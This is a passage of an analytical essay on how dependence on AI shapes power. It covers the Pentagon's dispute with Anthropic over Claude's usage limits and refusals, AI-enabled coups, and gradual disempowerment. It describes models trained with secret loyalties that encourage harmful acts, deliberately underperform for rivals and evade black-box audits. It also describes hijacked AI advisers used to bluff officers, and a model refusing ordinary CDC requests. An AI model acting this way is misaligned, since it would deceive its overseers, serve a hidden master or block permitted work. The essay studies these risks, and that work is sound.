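A more serious allegation is still in dispute. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered engineers to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. According to Reuters, at least a hundred terminals went dark and Ukrainian troops lost communications. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, and the claim that Musk gave the order comes from unnamed sources.

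Even without the Kherson report, Starlink shows that a private supplier can limit an army's operations during a war. Ukraine stayed with Starlink because nothing else offered comparable coverage. The US government may also have seen that dependence as leverage. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for a deal on minerals. Musk denied the report.

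Starlink's operator can change coverage area by area during a battle because every message passes through its satellites. Anthropic had no such control over Claude because the military's copies ran on systems the company could not access.

### The quarrel over "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 and in 2025 received Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. These details come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

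Much of the use went through Maven, Palantir's platform for organising military intelligence. Analysts fed satellite images and drone footage from Maven into Claude and other language models to identify potential targets, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Officials also used the technology for one-page briefs that went up the chain of command.

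In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff. It told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic's terms for military users already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and the company agreed to drop most of its restrictions. But it refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI attacks people without a human making the decision.

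Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it believed Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job, given the harm a mistake could do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency that lawfully bought location records on millions of people would once have lacked the staff to study them all, but it could now use a model to build a profile of each person without breaking a promise to stay within the law.

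The two sides exchanged draft contract language for months. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

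Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk label, which the government normally uses for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He also banned military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would stop a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to write its adverts. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

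### Seven months to replace Claude

The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. The military used Claude in those operations, and sources told the BBC that it was still doing so in late September.

By June, about two-thirds of the transition was complete, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the Pentagon's technology (MeriTalk). On 10 September he put the figure at about 90% (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, 220 days after Hegseth's post and more than five weeks after his deadline.

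Michael told reporters that Maven had moved to other models "months ago". The BBC's sources said Claude was embedded in Maven and still widely used across the department until shortly before the announcement. Both accounts may be right if Maven switched early and other systems took longer, but outsiders can't check this.

Redirecting a platform's requests to another model can be quick, but retraining staff and adapting their procedures take longer. Suppose a military command has 500 procedures that use Claude, and its team can adapt and test five a day. Even if engineers replace the model in a day, adapting and testing the procedures would take 100 working days, or about five months. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems are "not just plug and play".

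Michael says the replacements are better, and that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and he gave no test results. An unnamed official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. This comparison isn't a fair test of the models either, because the official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox.

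The phase-out spared the Pentagon most of the loss that a sudden cutoff would have caused. Take the earlier example of a model worth 100 units a day and a substitute worth 90, and suppose the work moves to the substitute at an even pace over 220 days. If the old model keeps running during the switch, the user loses an average of 5 units a day, or 1,100 in total. If the old model disappears on the first day, half the work on average has no model during the switch, and the user loses an average of 55 units a day, or 12,100 in total. In a real emergency, the Pentagon would surely have hurried the switch, but it would have had to make it during a war.

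Anthropic did not try to exploit this dependence. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company could not have shut down the copies already in use, so its leverage came from its ability to withhold future models. The frontier has recently advanced 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a copy frozen for 220 days would fall about 8 points behind. That would be a handicap, but much less damaging than losing the model overnight.

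The Pentagon has since spread its work across at least three developers other than Anthropic. By late August it was deploying models from OpenAI and Google on classified networks, according to Michael, and by September Maven's users also had Grok. Michael called the earlier reliance on one model a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute", because the chosen supplier might also have fallen behind its competitors.

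### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against them on 27 August. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They were reluctant to manage the military's AI purchases during a war. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation 2–1.

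| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk consists of | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
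| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Lin found that an American company that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary planning sabotage. She also held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and exceeded its powers by banning contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. Her ruling also covered orders by eight other agencies, but it did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

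The law before the D.C. Circuit is broader. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without bad intentions, and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

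Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must either agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

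The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The rulings are compatible on the wording of the two laws but much harder to reconcile on the government's motive.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, the company argued that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor. The case was still open in mid-November.

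### Did Anthropic have a veto?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The accusation has a serious argument behind it. In a democracy, elected officials, legislators and courts decide what the armed forces may do, and voters can replace the officials. Voters did not elect Amodei and cannot replace him. If the military depends on one model, and its developer decides which lawful operations that model may support, a private company is making part of the country's defence policy. The developer could also change its mind, or come under the control of someone with worse judgement.

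Michael's best evidence is a meeting on 4 December 2025. According to his sworn statement, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack could not safely wait for such a call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and before the designation Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

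The government's original technical case was weaker. In his memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the government did not answer the company's evidence that it could not. Anthropic also couldn't see the military's prompts, so it might not have known if someone broke its rules. The government eventually dropped the claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

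Anthropic could still train a model to refuse some requests before handing it over. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". In 2025, Claude had already refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found nothing to suggest malice.

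The Pentagon could test each new model before approving it, so it would probably have noticed if a model refused ordinary military tasks, though it might have missed rarer refusals. The same applies to any supplier's model, and the government conceded in Judge Lin's court that Claude was inherently no riskier than other "black box" systems.

Anthropic therefore had less than a veto. It could refuse to license or build a product for two purposes. That refusal could block the Pentagon only while nobody else could do the work on classified networks, and even then the Pentagon could break the contract with little chance of being found out. Lin's account does not show that Anthropic ever stopped an operation. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC in November that the company's terms also forbade battlefield management and weapons development.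 Anthropic held out on only two uses in the negotiations.

### Did the state punish a supplier for its limits?

Anthropic's supporters think the government committed the greater abuse of power. A buyer that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, but the government tried to make other companies stop dealing with Anthropic and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out. If a state can do that whenever a company objects to surveillance or autonomous weapons, few companies will object, and the public will lose a check on how officials use AI. The risk is greatest where the law lags behind the technology, because "all lawful uses" then permits a great deal.

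The government's own documents provide much of the evidence for this view. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Hegseth had threatened either to exclude the company as dangerous or to compel its services as essential. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on the draft contract. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its model for finding software vulnerabilities. When Lin first suspended the measures, she wrote that if the chain of command was the concern, the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*).

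Some of this evidence is ambiguous. The Pentagon may have kept using Claude for months only because it could not replace it sooner, and a government may want a company's help with software security while distrusting its model in weapons. The Pentagon also could not keep Claude out of its systems just by no longer buying it, because contractors build models into the systems they sell to the military. It needed some rule covering those systems too, and the D.C. Circuit upheld a rule roughly like that.

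This reasoning does not justify extending the ban to contractors' unrelated business. A boot manufacturer's use of Claude for its adverts does not affect whether a missile defence system works. The most convincing reading is that the Pentagon had a genuine reason to replace Claude in its own systems, but that the government used the wider ban to punish Anthropic.

The wider ban also gave the government most of its leverage. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years, while the company says the blacklisting has cost it billions in lost business. Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times what the government could have inflicted by cancelling the agreement. In Emerson's terms, Anthropic depended on the Pentagon mostly through other customers, who needed to keep their own government contracts.

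Even so, Anthropic did not give in. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion, according to CNBC. A smaller company that earned most of its revenue from the military could hardly have held out for nine months, let alone paid for two lawsuits. The Pentagon is also less likely to be in a weak position if another supplier refuses. With several approved models, it can drop one supplier and move the work to the others. Hegseth has also ordered his department to put the "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. The main limits on the military's use of those models would then be the law and officials' willingness to obey it, which would offer little protection if those officials were trying to seize power.

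## Could a small group use AI to take over a state?

Officials who wanted to seize power in 2026 would still have needed help from thousands of people. Soldiers would have had to obey illegal orders, civil servants to keep the ministries running, and other armed units to stay in their barracks. AI that could do these people's jobs would remove most of the need for their help and make possible an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes state power by relying on AI instead of many human supporters. There is no known case of one, and the systems of 2026 could not replace an army. The danger would be greatest if a head of state gained an automated army that obeyed him personally, or if most of the state ran on one company's model.

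### The power to refuse

The fullest case for taking this danger seriously is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They begin with the point that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse an order, carry it out badly or tell a journalist about it, which makes illegal orders risky to give. This also helps explain why military coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

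Davidson and his co-authors then suppose that AI becomes better than the top human experts at the skills a coup requires, and that robots can do the physical work. They calculate that if AI systems were as efficient as the human brain by 2030, a leading company could afford to run between 1 billion and 10 billion copies. Each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would be equivalent to 5 to 50 billion workers. They also cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could cut this to less than $1, though they accept that robots are still far from matching people at every task.

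A leader with an AI workforce would no longer have to win anyone's support. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an AI system will reliably refuse only if its developers have trained it to. Whoever controls the training would therefore have a lot of influence over which orders the state carries out.

### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

A head of state might openly demand that military AI obey him. He could reasonably argue that he is the formal head of the armed forces, as heads of state often are, and that existing military AI follows instructions while human operators check that they are legal. But nobody has yet had to specify what an autonomous weapon should do when a president and a supreme court disagree about the law. If its designers train it to follow both the law and the president without specifying which takes priority, it may carry out an illegal order.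 A government at war might deploy it before anyone had resolved this.

American law might not prevent a small group from using AI to take over the state. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson argues that the US Constitution clearly aims to limit the president's control of the military, but he isn't confident that its text, which was written without robots in mind, would rule out a robot army loyal to the president.

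A secret loyalty would let someone control an AI system without official authority over it. *AI Integrity* (2026) compares the groups that might try to plant one. Company insiders have direct access to training, and foreign states can recruit those insiders or break into the network. Terrorists have less money and expertise, and would probably have to tamper with public data. Forethought worries most about company executives. Once AI systems build their successors, an executive could order one generation to pass a hidden loyalty to the next, until a model with that loyalty helped design weapons. Even if the army tested those weapons carefully, it might miss a loyalty planted years earlier inside the company.

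Exclusive access means that a few people can use far better AI than everyone else for strategy, weapons design, persuasion and hacking. This could happen if rising costs, faster research or a government-led merger left only one or two leading developers. It could also happen within a company. Many employees now use models with few safeguards, and the public gets a restricted version some months later. If AI replaced the researchers, senior executives might be the only people with full access. Such a lead could give a small group a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of its own country, even if foreign rivals were close behind.

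These dangers also make one another worse. An executive whose AI workforce openly obeys him can have it build a secret loyalty to him into the next model. If his company is far ahead, outside auditors may lack the skill to detect that loyalty. The loyal model could then perform well for him and deliberately worse for everyone else, including officials who ask it how to protect themselves against him.

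### Routes to power

The group could take over existing military systems if it commanded them, had their secret loyalty or hacked into them. It would not need the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Davidson tells AXRP that controlling 10% of an automated force could be enough if the other 90% were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. In that case, a seemingly cautious rule that weapons should stand down when the law is unclear would help the plotters.

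Alternatively, the group could build its own force. Today this takes many workers and a long time, so a government would notice and stop it. A company with a near-monopoly on advanced AI might build factories and general-purpose robots for ordinary business, then switch them to making weapons. A head of state could misuse the procurement system to equip a personal guard. This route doesn't depend on an army automating first, but it requires much more capable AI than the other routes, and Davidson is less sure it would work.

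An elected leader could take over a state by dismantling the checks on his power until nobody can remove him, which political scientists call an executive coup. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which had been a democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. AI could help such a leader find legal loopholes, enforce neglected laws against opponents only, and watch far more people than his security service has the staff to watch. He could also replace uncooperative officials, including those whose job is to check him, such as members of an electoral commission.

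Davidson thinks the risk of an executive coup is especially large in fairly autocratic countries, such as China and Russia, where the leader has already completed much of the process. In a democracy, a head of state still has an advantage over a company executive because he can claim a legitimate reason for each step and take it in public, while the executive has to keep a technical secret for years.

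### Making success look inevitable

In his book *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied how coups succeed without AI and concluded that a coup is mainly a problem of coordination. According to the bookseller BookCurl's description of the book, he drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that officers find it hard to tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, so each tries to guess what the others will do.

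Suppose an officer dislikes a coup but badly wants to avoid being on the losing side. Being on that side would do him 100 units of harm, and helping the plotters would do him 20 through guilt, whoever wins. If the coup succeeds with probability *p*, his expected harm is 20 + 100(1 − *p*) if he helps and 100*p* if he resists, so he will help if *p* is above 0.6. If a thousand such officers raise their estimate of the coup's chances from 50% to 70%, they will all switch from resisting to helping, even though none of them likes the coup any more than before.

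Plotters therefore try to bluff senior officers into thinking that most of the army has already joined. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. Davidson describes two methods from Singh's book. Plotters can seize a radio station and broadcast a believable claim of victory, or they can call the top commanders together and announce that everyone present supports the coup. When nobody objects, officers who had promised nothing conclude that the others are in on it. A small minority can win this way because a loyal majority may never find out that it is the majority.

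An automated force would change only part of this. The plotters wouldn't need to bluff robots that obey them about who is winning, so they could use those robots to seize the buildings. Human officers elsewhere would then see armed units in control and nobody resisting, as they do in an ordinary coup.

Plotters could also use AI to bluff. If most officers asked the same system for strategic advice, whoever controlled it could have every copy tell them at once that the coup had won. In the example above, this would only have to raise their estimate from 50% to 70%. An officer knows that a plotter may be behind a radio broadcast, but he may have trusted his AI adviser for years. If he knows that his colleagues use the same system, he can also guess that they have just heard the same claim. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh's argument draws heavily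 on this sort of common knowledge, in which people know what others know.

The trick might still fail, because officers can telephone one another and those who suspect hacking will discount the advice. Officers who used several unrelated advisers would probably get contradictory answers, which would be a warning that someone had tampered with one of them.

### One model in every agency

Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of ten government agencies, and each has a 50% chance of cooperating. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten cooperate is about 1 in 1,000. If a single AI system has replaced their staff and makes the same decision in every agency, with the same 50% chance of cooperating, the chance rises to 50%.

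| Who makes the decisions in the ten agencies | Chance that no agency refuses |
|---|---|
| Ten independent staffs | about 0.1% |
| Three independent models, each in several agencies | 12.5% |
| Three such models, one of them loyal to the plotters | 25% |
| One model in all ten agencies | 50% |
| One model, loyal to the plotters | 100% |

The first figure is too low for real people, since Singh's work suggests that officials watch one another before they decide. Models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes, so the figures for three models are optimistic too. But the models probably wouldn't share a secret loyalty in that way. According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, one plotter is unlikely to penetrate every leading company at once. A government that suspects one company's model could have two others check its work.

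That defence fails if one company is so far ahead that no comparable model exists to do the checking. According to the post, such a lead is more likely than not, because AI progress is likely to accelerate sharply. So far, leading companies have usually been only weeks or months apart, but much faster research could widen the gap.

Forethought adds that a sole developer might be the only organisation able to audit its models, and might audit them using AI systems with the same hidden loyalty. Its AI might also design most of the army's equipment and reuse the same software throughout. An attacker could then take over a large part of the force by exploiting only a few flaws.

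Davidson knows of no case in which a weapons manufacturer used its products to stage a coup. Armies train their own soldiers to operate weapons and buy those weapons from several manufacturers, which would have to conspire with one another. A single company that supplied autonomous weapons would face neither obstacle. The Pentagon's decision in 2026 to spread its classified work over several developers therefore offered some protection against a coup as well as against interruptions in service, though those models were analysing intelligence and drafting briefs, not replacing soldiers.

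### Can auditors find a hidden loyalty?

Researchers have already trained AI models to have a simple secret loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three small open-weight models to favour a particular politician. When a user held certain extreme views, the models encouraged harmful actions that would benefit this politician. The models did this in about 70% of test conversations where they were supposed to, but in at most 2.5% of similar conversations where the user didn't hold those views, and in at most 1% of those about other politicians. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

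Lamerton and Roger then tested whether an auditor could expose the loyalty by questioning the models and analysing their replies, without examining the models' internals. They tried five techniques and varied how much information the auditor had.

| What the auditor knew | Share of attempts that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| The model might have a hidden objective | 0% |
| It might have a secret loyalty | 0% |
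| It might have a secret loyalty, and what would trigger it | 0% |
| It might have a secret loyalty, and whom it would serve | 0–17%, depending on model and technique |

An automated auditing agent did little better. Even with full information, it was hard to be sure whether a model had been trained to be loyal. The agent drew out loyal behaviour in 40–50% of conversations with the trained models, but the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before this training. Comparing the politician with others gave clearer evidence of whom the medium-sized model was loyal to.

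Inspecting the training data worked better. Another AI model read sampled conversations and rated how worrying each one was. In one dataset, five of the seven highest-rated conversations came from the tampered portion. In the dataset with the smallest tampered portion, one of the three highest-rated conversations did, which would still be enough to start an investigation. But outsiders rarely see a company's training data, and Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated attackers may be able to plant a trait through data that looks harmless.

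These models were much smaller than frontier models, and the audits used small samples. The loyalty was also narrow. The models encouraged a user who already held extreme views, which is far less than planning a takeover over several years. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats it as an open question whether current methods can produce a model that looks for opportunities to help its master and chooses its own actions.

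Examining a model's internal workings may be more effective than questioning it. Lamerton and Roger cite 2025 work by Marks and colleagues that recovered a hidden objective this way, and another study that detected hidden behaviours with fairly simple internal tests. Nobody knows whether such tests would work on a model that its makers had trained to defeat them.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* says that external audits could probably catch a secret loyalty today, though this may change. Lamerton and Roger's results are evidence against this claim for a narrow loyalty. A loyalty useful for a coup might be easier to catch, because it would have to affect the model's behaviour in many more situations. But a more capable model might be better at recognising a test.

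*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, points out that a secret loyalty serves a specific person or organisation, which gives auditors something to look for. The LessWrong post estimates that about 25 people or organisations are most worth testing for, or between 500 and 2,000 if one includes technical insiders at the leading companies.

Even with a short list of names, the auditor still has to guess what triggers the loyalty. Testing 25 names in 1,000 situations each, with 20 conversations per combination, would take 500,000 conversations. Testing 2,000 names would take 40 million. Lamerton and Roger consider such an exhaustive search impractical, so auditors would have to start with the most likely suspects and situations.

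### Does restricted access to Mythos matter?

In 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

This is selective access, but not yet the exclusive access that Forethought fears. No single conspirator controls the model, and some of the organisations that have it are among the best placed to defend against it. Forethought had recommended that companies share powerful hacking tools first with the people who secure critical systems. The advantage may also be short-lived, since open-weight models have been only months behind in cybersecurity.

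Anthropic's executives chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview. After the export order in June, the US government decided who regained access first to its successor, Mythos 5. A handful of executives and officials could therefore decide who had the best available tool for attacking or defending important networks. None of the published rules for these choices would have stopped them from favouring a political ally, and the public has no vote on who gets access.

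Mythos-class models could not carry out Forethought's hacking route in 2026, because there was no large force of autonomous weapons to hijack. Plotters would need much less to break into military communications and make a coup look as if it had already succeeded, but they would still need armed people in the right buildings. Access to Mythos also does not give a comparable monopoly on the other skills Forethought lists. For example, companies already sell highly persuasive models to the public.

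### What could stop a coup

The argument's most obvious weakness is that it depends on AI that doesn't exist. Davidson and his co-authors accept this, but they wrote in 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders considered such AI plausible within five or ten years. AI may also acquire the necessary skills at different times. Davidson expects strategic planning to arrive later than coding or mathematics, because a developer can check a program automatically but cannot easily tell whether a political plan would have worked. Partial automation might still be enough for a coup if a few loyal units could seize the capital while the rest of the army hesitated.

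Military procurement would also make a takeover harder. Davidson expects hundreds of specialised AI systems, rather than copies of one chatbot, to control hundreds of kinds of equipment, and human contractors or other AI systems to review the designs. The precautions armies already take against Chinese spies could also expose a disloyal executive. Davidson concedes that a company might find it too hard to build a hidden means of control into all these systems.

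Forethought replies that an arms race could push armies to deploy new systems before testing them properly. Recent events give some support to both sides. The Pentagon began using Claude during intense competition over AI, but then took 220 days to replace it, even though the replacement involved mostly software. Slow procurement would give auditors more time to find a hidden loyalty, but it would also leave the army dependent on the compromised system for months after they found one.

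A company conspiracy could also leak. Davidson imagines somebody inventing a better test five years later, running it on a stored copy of an old model and discovering what the company had done. The plotter would have to control every copy, every record of the training and everyone who had helped. Automating the research would leave fewer possible witnesses. But the plotter would still have to instruct the AI, and the LessWrong post argues that others could catch him by monitoring those conversations.

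Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, suggested that executives might also hesitate because a model trained to hide its loyalty could be hiding aims of its own. Davidson doubted that this would deter a company that already considered its model safe enough to sell. But he accepted that a plotter would probably want to spread the model faster than planned, which might make an executive who feared misalignment hold back.

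Filan also asked why other people wouldn't use AI to stop the plotters. If several companies have similar models, opposition parties, courts and local governments can get good advice too. Davidson answers that advice does not give them control of the machinery. An opponent's AI might correctly conclude that the president is breaking the law, but it can't give orders to the army's robots. Rival institutions are therefore most useful before an army automates, while they can still influence whom its systems obey. This weakens Forethought's case where legislatures and courts act early, but does little to weaken it in countries where they have already lost their independence.

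After a successful coup, the new rulers still have to run the country. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one. The military government needed the cooperation of people outside the army and could not get it by force. Davidson argues that sufficiently advanced AI could replace those people too.

That reply requires far more automation than the coup itself. A few thousand robots might be enough to seize a capital, but running a country without its population would require automated farms, hospitals, power stations and ports. If military automation came ten years before the rest, the new rulers would be vulnerable to strikes and resignations for those ten years. An elected president would be in a stronger position, because many citizens would keep obeying him out of habit or support. Davidson expects such a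 president to use as little visible force as possible, and to use the drones mostly to send protesters home.

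## Could people lose power without anyone seizing it?

People might lose power without anyone choosing to take it from them. Companies, voters and officials could each hand work over to AI for sensible reasons, until institutions no longer needed people and had little reason to listen to them. A second danger is that an AI system a whole society relies on could turn out to be misaligned and act on aims nobody gave it. Neither has happened. The case for the first rests mostly on historical parallels and a few studies of people losing skills. The case for the second rests on arguments about how developers train AI and, since July 2026, on one serious incident.

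### Why institutions need people

Large institutions serve people partly because of elections and laws, and partly because they need people to work, buy things, pay taxes and fight. That need gives people some influence even over a ruler they can't vote out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could weaken both kinds of influence as it replaces human labour and thinking, even if it improves only in small steps.

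People influence what companies produce by how they spend their wages. If AI does most jobs more cheaply, less income goes to wages, and companies have more reason to supply the owners of AI than ordinary households. People would also make fewer economic decisions. A fund manager who insists on reviewing every trade will lose clients to a rival whose AI trades unsupervised, if the rival's results are better.

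Medicine shows early signs of this pressure. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. The trial used written cases, which leave out much of a doctor's work, but a hospital manager who took the scores at face value would see an argument for removing the doctor from the decision.

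People also shape culture by writing songs, news stories and sermons and choosing which to pass on. An idea that ruins its followers' lives tends to lose them. This check would weaken if AI systems wrote most of what people read and other AI systems selected and summarised it, since an idea could then spread without doing its readers any good. Culture is the hardest part of the argument to test. Experiments show that a conversation with AI can shift someone's opinion on a policy, but that is a much smaller change than a shift in what a society values.

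The state depends on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year. Workers get 60 as wages, owners get 40 as profit, and the state taxes both at 30%. Now suppose AI triples output but halves wages.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Profits | 40 | 270 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 10% |

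If a strike cut wages by half for a year and profits held up, the state would lose 30% of its revenue before the change and only 5% after it. In practice, a strike in the old economy would also have destroyed much of the profit, so the workers' real loss of leverage is larger. In Emerson's terms, the state now depends less on its citizens, who still depend on it at least as much as before.

### How one loss leads to another

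People can often use one institution to correct another. Voters can make a government regulate companies, and journalists can expose a corrupt government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these corrections become less reliable if people are losing influence everywhere at once. Companies that profit from AI can spend more on lobbying against regulation. A public that gets its news through AI may find it harder to agree on what the problem is. A government that takes control of the AI companies to protect its citizens would rely on those companies' income and need its citizens' taxes even less.

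People can use AI for a great deal of work without being disempowered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that they may still have the right to decide, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. It counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain their influence. By that standard, a ministry that drafts every letter with AI has lost little if its staff could write the letters themselves next month.

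Gradual disempowerment also doesn't require a dominant system. Ten competing models could replace workers as thoroughly as one, and competition might speed up the process. But a single dominant system would make the change harder to reverse, because a society that wanted to return some of the work to people would have to bargain with the one supplier it couldn't do without.

### The comparison with oil states

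Some governments get most of their income from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call these rentier states, and the usual example is a country that exports oil. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could put many governments and companies in the same position. If most of their income came from AI, they would gain little by educating people or keeping them healthy, because those people would no longer produce the income.

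The evidence from oil is suggestive but disputed. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* describes two decades of research linking oil to autocracy, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slower growth, but questions how general the link is. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. This fits a model described by Princeton University, in which regions with more human and social capital before extraction begins are much more likely to avoid the resource curse. But a shock such as a fall in commodity prices can make even a diversified region dependent on its resources, and that dependence may be hard to escape.

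If AI works like oil in this respect, the strength of a country's institutions when the money starts to arrive matters most. That would be fairly good for established democracies and bad for countries where courts and parliaments are already weak.

AI looks worse than oil in two ways. An oil state still needs people to staff its hospitals and police its streets, but sufficiently advanced AI could do that work too. Oil also lies within the territory of the state that taxes it. A country that relies on a foreign company's model could lose the wages it used to tax while another government taxes most of the profits, so it would have the political problems of an oil state without similar revenue.

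### Harms that make one another worse

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales describes another route to disaster that nobody has to plan. He claims that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these will do much more damage together than separately, and that the total could be a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. The harms he lists include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, easier access to biological weapons, accidents and lower wages.

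For example, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A similar attack in the middle of an epidemic could stop hospitals from reporting new cases. If AI-generated false reports were also persuading people to refuse vaccines, officials might not notice until the disease had spread widely. A government that had lost tax revenue to automation would then have less money to respond. Together, these three problems would do far more damage than if they had happened in different decades.

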